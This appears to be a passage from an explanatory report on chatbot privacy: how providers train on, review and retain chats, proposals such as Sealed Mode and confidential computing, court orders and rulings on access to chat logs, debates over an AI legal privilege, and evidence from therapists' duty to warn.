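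An assistant can also ask some questions and then answer for each case that remains. Each yes-or-no fact the user is happy to give halves the number of cases. If she doesn't mind saying that she has no debt and some other savings, the assistant needs to cover only two cases, and she can keep quiet about her job.

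## How providers handle chats, and the Sealed Mode proposal

A conditional answer lets a user keep a fact to herself. A company can also try to make the fact safer to share, but the need for this depends on how it handles chats now. The legal scholar Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and settings of five consumer chatbots as they stood on 23 February 2026. These sources show what each company may do with a chat, but not how often it does so.

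| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Limits of opting out | How long the company keeps reviewed or flagged chats | Ads in chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation for training | Not disclosed | Yes, for some US users |
| Gemini | Yes, while it saves the user's activity | New chats no longer stay in the history | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | No |
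| Claude | Yes | Chats flagged for safety can still train safety models | Up to 2 years | No |
| Grok | Yes | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation for training | Not disclosed | No, but X, which hosts it, carries ads |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Not disclosed | None disclosed |

### Which fears the policies bear out

Users who expect a company to train on their chats are mostly right. Christakis concludes that all five companies do so by default, although he found DeepSeek's settings too unclear to be sure. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports the same default at six American companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and that some offer no way to opt out. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that ChatGPT still had this default in November 2026.

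It is less clear that training exposes anyone. Christakis describes a study in which Stanford and Yale researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of a Harry Potter novel by asking it to continue sentences from the book. A stranger trying to extract someone's chat this way would usually not know how it began. Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating one user's private conversation to another.

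All five companies also let people read some chats, for example to check quality or investigate misuse. In September 2026, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to review conversations, including some with personal information. Any one chat is still unlikely to reach them. If 500 reviewers each read 100 chats a day, five days a week, they would read 250,000 chats a week. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in early 2026, so even if each user had only one chat a week, the reviewers would see about one chat in 3,200. The odds are probably higher for people with more to hide, because companies also review chats that their safety software flags, and the software is more likely to flag a message about suicide than one about a spreadsheet.

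Deleting a chat does less than most people in the British survey believed. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, and users can't delete those copies. Google first disconnects the copies from the user's account, but their contents can still identify the user. Anthropic removes deleted chats within 30 days unless its safety software has flagged them. It can keep the software's scores, though not the conversation itself, for up to seven years.

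Fears about advertising became more realistic on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on its Free and Go plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads a "last resort" less than two years earlier. By default, OpenAI can use past chats and saved memories to choose the ads. It excludes sensitive topics and gives advertisers only aggregate results, not what any particular person typed.

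The policies give less support to the fear that a credit agency or insurer will buy people's chats, since all five companies commit in some form not to sell user data. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford research, imagines a case where someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, the company classifies them as having a health problem, they start seeing ads for medicines, and the information finally reaches an insurer. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely combine chats with data from their other products, but the last step is conjecture. Leaks are better documented, and Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, lists open databases and sharing features among the causes of past incidents.

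Because human reviewers may read Gemini chats, Google warns users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Someone with a medical question often can't follow that warning and still get a useful answer. Christakis also asked the five chatbots whether unpublished ideas could leak to other users. Each called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions, such as keeping to generalities or calling a new idea "Concept X". Chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' practices, but anyone who follows their advice will write a vaguer prompt.

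### Opt-outs, temporary chats and locked chats

*Tracking Conversations* (2026) sorts chatbot privacy controls into memory settings, training opt-outs and temporary chats. Each addresses a different worry, but the company still receives the user's words with all three.

ChatGPT users who opt out of training keep their chat history, but if they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Opting out is less convenient in Gemini, because the setting that stops training also stops Gemini from saving new chats to the user's history. She must then describe her situation again each time, and may leave something out. Anthropic may keep a user's chats for up to five years if she agrees to training, compared with 30 days if she refuses, although deleting a chat overrides the longer period.

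A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, the assistant's memory and the training data. In ChatGPT, it also has no ads. Temporary chats help users who worry that a fact will resurface in a later answer more than those who fear that a stranger will read the chat, because OpenAI still receives the text, can check it for misuse and may keep it for up to 30 days.

In October 2026, OpenAI added a way to lock chosen chats with a PIN, which hides them from the user's history and search. According to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026), the lock doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chats or uses them for training. It could still be the right protection for a woman who fears that her husband will pick up her phone, but it doesn't protect her chats from OpenAI. A user who thinks it does may say more than she otherwise would.

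### What Sealed Mode would change

Christakis proposes *Sealed Mode*, a separate and clearly labeled part of a chatbot for subjects where exposure could do serious harm. His main example is health and wellbeing, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to legal consultations.

The company could not train on sealed chats, show ads in them or use them to choose ads elsewhere. It would delete them quickly by default, keeping only a short log for security and abuse prevention. Staff could not sample them at random to check quality. Anyone who needed to open one would get access only for that task, and a tamper-proof log would record the access for independent reviewers.

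Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a health profile listing the user's age range, conditions, medicines and allergies, if she agreed. She could view or delete the profile at any time, and the company could not use it in her ordinary chats. Someone on blood thinners would have to mention them only once, and the assistant could take them into account whenever she asked about a painkiller.

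Christakis would let software check chats for imminent threats of self-harm and certain kinds of abuse, and pass the most serious cases to a human. He would also allow narrow safety exceptions to the ban on training. Because of the checks, patients who hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians for fear of a difficult follow-up might hide them from Sealed Mode too. Without the checks, the promise of confidentiality would be stronger, but nobody at the company could step in.

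To stop people from using Sealed Mode to hide harmful requests, Christakis suggests limiting it to its stated subject, so that a health lane would refuse or redirect other questions. But people's problems often cross subjects. If the health lane refuses a debt question from a woman whose illness keeps her from working, she might ask it in an ordinary chat without mentioning the illness.

Christakis says his recommendations need testing and does not prescribe a single design. His summary for privacy professionals, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, considers oversight ranging from a company's own declaration to certification by regulators. He insists on some independent way to verify the protections, since otherwise Sealed Mode could be just another promise.

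### Making chats unreadable to the company

A user who runs a model on her own device doesn't have to trust a company with her chats, because no company receives them. But these models are usually smaller and less capable, often lack memory and web search, and require suitable hardware and some skill. They may also need more context, as the smallest model did in the search for the minimum prompt, so someone could tell a local model more and still get worse advice.

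*Confidential computing* is meant to offer similar privacy with a large model. The company runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a server designed to keep its contents unreadable to the rest of the machine and its administrators. Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Meta's version, Private Processing, at first handled only tasks such as summarizing WhatsApp messages. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced that it would extend this protection to conversations with its assistant in a feature called Incognito Chat, as Reuters reported in *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

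*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls Incognito Chat the first real deployment of something like Sealed Mode. Christakis is judging the product by his own proposal. Neither scholar assessed the technology, and their description of how it works draws on Meta's documents and two outside audits.

The system depends on *attestation*, a way for the server to prove which software it is running before the phone sends anything private. In outline, it works like this:

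1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can tell who the user is but can't read the message. Meta receives the encrypted message without learning who sent it.
2. The server's chip computes a short fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public record of the versions that Meta has released for auditors to examine.
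4. If the fingerprints differ, the phone refuses to send the question. If they match, it encrypts the question with a temporary key that only the protected area shares.
5. The model reads the question inside the protected area, writes an answer and encrypts it. The server then clears the data from its memory.

A successful check is good evidence that a genuine chip is running a known version of the software, but the software may still have flaws and someone may still be able to break into the hardware. Trail of Bits, a security company, found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. One could have let an attacker who controlled the surrounding server read protected memory, presumably even while the protected area ran the software Meta had published. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Other researchers have broken into similar protected areas by tapping the connection between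 a server's processor and its memory, which requires physical access that Meta has to its own machines.

Attestation also doesn't stop Meta and the relay from combining what each knows to identify a user. NCC Group, another security company, pointed out this risk after auditing the message summaries. It also confirmed from the source code that the summary service kept no data. Attestation doesn't protect the phone either. Meta also makes WhatsApp, the app that checks Meta's servers, and anyone looking at the screen can read an open chat.

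Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that this hardware does not settle the conflict between private messaging and AI. But the hardware gives users a protection that an ordinary policy can't, because Meta will not have a store of readable incognito chats to use in new ways if it later changes its policy.

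| Option | Can the company train on the chat? | Can staff read it? | Does the assistant remember earlier chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with training off | Only if the user rates a reply | Yes | Yes, if memory is on |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | No | Yes | No |
| Sealed Mode, as proposed | No, with narrow safety exceptions | In exceptional, logged cases | Yes, through a separate profile |
| WhatsApp Incognito Chat | No | Only if the user reports the chat | No |
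| Model on the user's own device | No | No | Often not |

### What users and companies give up

Incognito Chat forgets the conversation when the user leaves it, which could cancel out some of the benefit of greater openness. Suppose that 100 people who are about to lose their jobs ask whether to lock up their savings. In an ordinary chat, 20 mention the coming job loss, and the assistant remembers it from an earlier conversation for another 15. An incognito chat starts with no memory, so the assistant would know about more of them only if more than 35 mentioned it. Christakis and Swire suggest that users' own devices could store the memory instead, which would avoid this trade-off if the device supplied the relevant facts with each question.

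Confidentiality also limits safety review. Meta runs its safety software inside the protected area, where it can refuse a request without notifying the company. It can also temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get around a refusal. But it can miss ambiguous requests and harmful plans that develop over many messages, and no human reviewer can look for what it missed. Meta will have less evidence of what its assistant told people, which could make it harder to hold the company responsible for bad advice.

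OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, a partial answer to the safety problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the system would detect risks that become visible only across several interactions, while the company still keeps no prompts or answers. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). At the time, business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

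*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September 2026. The arrangement lets business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and sends safety alerts directly to them. In November, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, its own form of confidential computing, with a small group of businesses. Faisal quotes the employee leading that work, who called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". For now, both companies' new protections are for businesses, so they don't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about her marriage.

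### Whether people would say more

No published experiment appears to have varied a chatbot's privacy terms and measured both what people disclosed and whether they got better answers. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads users to "withhold key details", but he does not measure how often this happens. He cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information. The survey result suggests that many people would welcome Sealed Mode, but not that they would reveal more in it.

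The indirect evidence is mixed. Users of local models report sharing more, and one student in Nezhad's study stopped anonymizing his prompts after changing two settings. But in older surveys, elaborate promises of confidentiality discouraged people, and a long explanation of trusted hardware might do the same.

Few users can judge attestation, so a false promise in plain language might persuade them more than a real guarantee they don't understand. An experiment could test this with three groups using the same model. The first would get the ordinary terms, the second a promise that nobody will read the chat, and the third an explanation that the company can't read it and that outsiders have checked this. The researchers would have to provide the protections they described. They would also need to know the relevant facts independently of the chats, perhaps from medical records participants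 had agreed to share, so experts could judge whether the advice suited each participant.

Measuring disclosure alone would take far fewer participants. Suppose a guarantee raises the share of people who mention a decisive fact from 60% to 70%. By the usual standards, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one in three of those extra disclosures turns bad advice into good, the share who get good advice rises from 60% to 63.3%, and detecting that would take about 3,300 people in each group. An experiment could easily be large enough to show that a guarantee makes people more open but too small to show whether it helps them.

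### Who goes missing from the training data

Companies train on chats partly to learn what users want. If the people with the most sensitive problems opt out, avoid the subject or leave out key facts, the resulting models could serve those people less well. This effect has not been established, but an example shows how it could happen.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about the five-year savings account and 200 of them are about to lose their income, twice the share in the earlier example. If nobody mentions work, the best advice is to keep cash, because locking the money has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. Now suppose 60% of the people losing their income keep their chats out of training, compared with 20% of everyone else. The training data then include chats from 80 people who are losing their income and 640 who are not, so the share at risk appears to be 11% instead of 20%. That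 is below the 14% at which the advice changes, so a model that learned its default from these chats would recommend locking the money.

Opt-outs alone are unlikely to have such a large effect. Suppose 70 of the 1,000 savers opted out, about the same share as in the British survey. The advice would change only if at least 68 of them were losing their income. Leaving that fact out of the chat could matter more. If 120 of the 200 people losing their income hide it but stay in the training data, they look like ordinary savers, and the share at risk appears to be only 8%.

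Real models learn how common unemployment is from news, statistics and other text as well as from chats. Chats are probably more useful for learning what people mean by vague remarks. Someone hiding a job loss might write that she wants "some flexibility", and a model trained mainly on more open users may not learn to treat this as a warning. The company also can't see that its advice failed her unless she comes back and says so.

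Better protection could make this problem worse. If people speak most freely in sealed or incognito chats, the company can't learn from some of the most informative conversations. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to rely instead on public and licensed text, material written by other models, and conversations that users choose to report. They also mention methods that learn on users' devices and send back only combined results. A company could invite people to donate individual sealed chats for training, but those who agreed would probably have the least to hide.

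## Court and police access to chats, and proposals for legal confidentiality

A company that promises to delete a chat or to keep its staff from reading it must still obey court orders. As long as the company holds a readable copy, a judge can order it to preserve the chat, give it to the other side in a lawsuit or let the public see it. Police with a warrant can also take a copy from the user's laptop.

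A *privilege* is a legal right to keep certain communications out of evidence even when they are relevant to a case. The best known covers what clients tell their lawyers. A privacy policy only describes what a company will do with data, and it usually lets the company comply with legal demands. Suppose a woman hid a coming job loss when she applied for a loan, and the lender later sues her. If she told her lawyer about it afterwards, neither of them has to reveal the conversation, but if she told a chatbot, the lender can ask a judge for the chat. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*, a summary of the debate, warns of similar requests in divorces, employment claims and business disputes.

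### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted records of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve answers it would otherwise have deleted. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the order covered even temporary chats and paying developers' traffic, which OpenAI had normally kept for 30 days. The order exempted business customers with Enterprise or zero-retention contracts, according to Terms.Law's *OpenAI Court Case* (2025). Within days, Wang refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

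For more than four months, pressing "delete" therefore removed a chat from the user's history but not from OpenAI's storage. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by both sides and dated 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve new deletions as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the news publishers had named.

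On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. She declined to pause the order six days later, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*. She then refused to reconsider the order, finding the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate, as eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports. The logs were relevant partly because OpenAI had claimed that the newspaper manipulated evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. OpenAI appealed, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

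The chat logs went to the publishers' side of a lawsuit rather than to the public, so there was little chance that anyone would recognize a particular user, though removing names does not rule this out. Most of the users had no connection to the case and no practical way to keep their chats out of it.

### Why Heppner's chats were not privileged

Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal investigation. He had lawyers, but used Claude on his own initiative to write reports about his possible defense. The FBI later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled on 10 February 2026 that prosecutors could read them, and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026).

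Attorney-client privilege protects only confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim. He also found that the chats weren't confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. He cited the January order in the OpenAI case for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily give a company.

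Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude to talk to them. Rakoff answered that they had not told him to do so, and that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. If they had directed him to use it, Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent, much as an accountant can. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers.

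Heppner also relied on the *work product* doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and that these documents neither came from the lawyers nor reflected their strategy at the time. He added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic.

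After reading this ruling, a represented defendant has good reason to leave out of a chat the facts needed for useful legal help. Better terms of service would only partly remove that reason. A product like Sealed Mode might have addressed Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but Claude would still not have been a lawyer. Preventing Anthropic from reading the chats would not have kept them from the FBI, which took them from Heppner, not the company.

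### Rulings that went the other way

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result for Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer. The company had demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, but the court treated her chats as work product. Other judges have since ruled both ways.

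| Case and date in 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Work product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *United States v. Heppner*, New York, 10 February | A defendant with lawyers, acting alone | No |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas, 3 June | A non-lawyer preparing for a lawsuit | It can be |
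| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| Massachusetts case, reported 3 August | The plaintiff's girlfriend | No |

The Colorado judge ruled that work product protection does not require a lawyer, because requiring one would further disadvantage people without lawyers (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The Texas judge decided after reading the disputed chats in private (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The Massachusetts court rejected work product protection, again because no lawyer was involved (Berkman, *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*, 2026).

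*Assini v Hayward* (2026) most closely matches the fear that an opponent in court will seek a user's chats directly from the AI company. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for John Recchio's prompts, uploads and the chatbot's answers. Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked the subpoena, adopting the Colorado judge's view that people can reasonably expect some privacy from a chatbot even when they know that a company stores what they type. The plaintiffs intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

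These decisions protect only preparation for a lawsuit, so they don't cover someone who asks about a rash, a marriage or a savings account when no dispute is expected. Those are the chats in which most people would weigh whether to mention something. Even in a lawsuit, an opponent can generally overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no other reasonable way to get it.

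Criminal investigators have a stronger tool, the warrant. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by Roth and Wexler, describes how a New York court refused in June 2026 to block a warrant ordering OpenAI to produce a defendant's chats. A privilege generally doesn't prevent such a seizure, though it can limit what investigators may read afterwards.

### What an AI privilege could cover

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested "some version of AI privilege" while promoting an AI health coach, according to Business Insider. On 5 June 2025, three weeks after the preservation order, he wrote on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. He did not say which chats the privilege would cover or what exceptions it would have. OpenAI was then fighting to keep its logs out of a lawsuit, so it had its own interest in such a privilege.

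Peter Swire, a legal scholar who later worked with Christakis to assess Meta's Incognito Chat, suggested a narrower privilege in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. It might apply when a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. Users would at least know when they had the privilege, but problems that cross subjects would be as awkward to handle as in Sealed Mode.

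Roth and Wexler, law professors at Berkeley and Columbia, think existing law could already protect some chats. Courts extend attorney-client privilege to outsiders, such as interpreters and accountants, when a client needs them to get legal help. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to chatbots. A client who used a chatbot to organize her story for an overworked public defender might pass, but a client who only wanted a second opinion would not. The privilege would belong to the client, who would have to prove that she needed the chatbot to get legal help. It would not cover chats that helped her commit a crime or fraud.

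They also argue that training on prompts shouldn't automatically destroy confidentiality, because the law requires a client to take reasonable steps to keep something secret, not to achieve perfect secrecy. They point out that the federal rules on work product expressly include material prepared by the parties themselves. They concede that Heppner might have lost under their approach too, if he could not show that he had needed Claude to get his lawyers' help.

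A broader privilege would require a new rule, which federal judges can create. The Supreme Court used that power in 1996 to recognize a privilege for psychotherapy. The International Center for Law & Economics assumes that users would hold an AI privilege, but asks whether companies would have to assert it for them. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to stored memories, records of an AI agent's actions and chats that mix protected subjects with others. The center says it would be hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company could still mine them for training or advertising. It suggests limiting the privilege to chats that companies cannot read or are legally forbidden to read.

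### The case against

Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* Rakoff quoted, argues that privileges protect relationships of trust with professionals who owe duties to the client and can face discipline, whereas a chatbot has no license to lose. Courts can compel people to produce diaries and letters to friends, which can be just as intimate as a chat. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's defense of the *Heppner* ruling, treats the chatbot as a party to the conversation, which makes typing to it more like telling someone else than keeping private notes.

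Chats can also be important evidence. A suspect in a Florida killing asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime, and Roth and Wexler accept that courts should see those prompts. If chats were privileged, people might even put incriminating documents through a chatbot to avoid having to disclose them.

One traditional defense of legal privilege is that it deprives courts of little evidence, because without it clients would never have made the damaging statements. That argument is weaker for chatbots than for lawyers, since most people in DuckDuckGo's survey didn't know that law enforcement can subpoena chats. Suppose 1,000 users have a legally risky fact to mention, 250 of them know the risk, and 40% of those 250 keep quiet because of it. Then 100 people hide the fact and 900 type it. A privilege could draw out at most 100 more disclosures, but it could prevent courts from obtaining the other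 900. If 800 knew the risk and the same share kept quiet, 320 would hide the fact and 680 would type it, so the case for a privilege grows stronger as more people learn that their chats can be subpoenaed.

A privilege for chats could also shield the AI company. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter in June 2025 for violent content, but a second account stayed active. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California for negligence.

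Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed on 3 December, finding that the company had not shown that the need for secrecy outweighed the public interest. She set their release for 8 December and allowed redactions for details such as advice on making weapons (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*).

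The shooter is dead, and attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. An AI privilege modeled on it could have kept the chats from the families unless an exception applied or the shooter's estate waived it. That would mainly have benefited the company the families were suing. An exception for suits over a provider's own conduct would avoid this, but it would also let strangers obtain a user's chats by suing OpenAI, as the newspaper did.

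The remaining objection is that reviewers can't help prevent violence if they can't read chats. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers could refer a case to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and that it was not then referring cases of self-harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, monitoring found a dangerous user but did not stop the attack. Monitoring may have stopped other attacks, but outsiders can't easily count them.

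### What happened when therapists had to warn

Psychotherapy offers a partial test of whether compulsory reporting makes people safer. In the late 1960s, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The police detained him briefly, but nobody warned her or her family, and he murdered her. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Many other states then adopted similar duties, but some only allowed therapists to break confidentiality.

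A warning can save a life, but a patient who expects one may not mention violent thoughts, and a therapist can't treat what the patient hides. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, tested the net effect by comparing state homicide rates from 1981 to 2003. Simplified, the model is

log(homicide rate) = α × duty to warn + β × permission to warn + controls + state effect + year effect + error

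The duty variable is 1 in years when a state has such a law and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes common to the whole country. The controls include unemployment, policing, cocaine and each state's own trend. α then measures how homicide changed when a state adopted a duty, compared with states that did not adopt one at that time.

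The estimated rise in the homicide rate was about 5%. Edwards (2014), the published version, reports an increase of 0.4 homicides per 100,000 people, or roughly 20 extra deaths a year in a state of five million. The effect was about seven percentage points larger when the data excluded killings by strangers, which fits a law about identifiable victims. It was similar whether courts or legislatures had created the duty. Edwards also ran the model on car theft, larceny and robbery, and only three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance.

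However, such a large effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar and the whole effect came from such patients, the number of homicides they committed would have had to rise by half. People who avoided treatment because of the law could account for some of the increase, but nobody counted them.

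The timing of the laws is another weakness. Edwards lists 22 states that adopted a firm duty during the study period, 17 of them between 1983 and 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities at different speeds. Edwards had no good direct measure of crack use, and a steady trend for each state can't capture a sudden rise and fall. Legal scholars also classify the laws differently. A 2002 review by Herbert and colleagues counted 27 states with a mandatory duty, fewer than Edwards did.

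The study also does not show that patients withheld more. In surveys that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in a later one 60% reported at least some added reluctance to discuss sensitive information. These are therapists' impressions, and Edwards notes that therapists had a motive to exaggerate the harm of a law that exposed them to lawsuits. Therapists may also have turned away risky patients, which would raise homicides even if patients withheld nothing.

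Clinicians' fear of lawsuits may have mattered more than the lawsuits did. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appellate cases over two decades, with only six verdicts for plaintiffs. Laws that required a warning seemed to protect clinicians better than laws that only allowed one, perhaps because they could more easily prove that they had followed a clear rule. AI companies might prefer a firm duty to report for the same reason, even if it made their users more guarded.

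### How far a chatbot resembles a therapist

OpenAI's stated policy allowed referrals to the police but did not promise one in every case, so it is closer to the laws that permit therapists to warn. Edwards found no reliable effect of those laws on homicide in either direction. But by the same list, only six jurisdictions adopted one during the study, too few to rule out an effect. The 5% result is therefore a reason for caution about forcing companies to report users, but it is only weak evidence about what they now do voluntarily.

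Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, but many chatbot users have never heard of them. Limits that users don't know about can't discourage them from talking. A well-publicized arrest could change that quickly, much as the Snowden disclosures seem to have changed what people looked up.

A therapist also judges a few patients at length, while a company has to search the messages of hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that 800 of 800 million weekly users are planning violence, and that software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 720 dangerous people and about 80,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers would have to read the flagged people's chats to dismiss many of the false alarms. The harmless people flagged would include novelists, worried parents and people describing intrusive thoughts, who would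 each have a reason to be vaguer next time.

Silence also has different consequences with a chatbot than with a therapist. When a violent patient stops confiding in a therapist, he loses treatment that might have prevented a crime. It is much less certain that a chatbot would have talked a violent user out of one, and some of what that user withholds may be requests for help with an attack. An AI company also has fewer options than a therapist. *No duty to warn in California* explains that the state's therapists now have only a duty to protect, so they can take another reasonable step instead of giving a warning. They can see a patient more often or arrange a hospital bed. OpenAI can refuse a request, suggest a crisis line, close an account or call the police.

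Chats with an AI are more like therapy when the user has no violent plans. She may want to discuss despair, an affair or an old offense, and would speak more freely if nobody could use her words against her. A narrow legal privilege with an exception for serious threats would let her do that without protecting a planned attack, if she understood the exception well enough not to fear it.

### What European law offers instead

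The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask the company that holds their data for a copy, correct mistakes, object to some uses and demand erasure. Health data get extra protection, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious violations. These rights apply to everyday chats, including the many that medical or legal privilege would not cover. But they are not a privilege themselves, because courts and police can still obtain chats through lawful procedures.

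Terms.Law reports that during the newspaper's lawsuit, OpenAI told European users it was suspending their right to erasure because of the American court order, relying on an exception for legal obligations. That exception refers to obligations under EU or member-state law, so it was a doubtful basis for obeying a judge in New York. Another exception, for defending legal claims, may have fitted better.

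European users fared better when the order ended, because the agreement did not require OpenAI to keep most of their deleted chats. The woman with the failing job could now ask OpenAI to erase what she had typed about it, and once the company complied, it would have nothing to hand over. A legal privilege would protect her even while OpenAI still had the chat.
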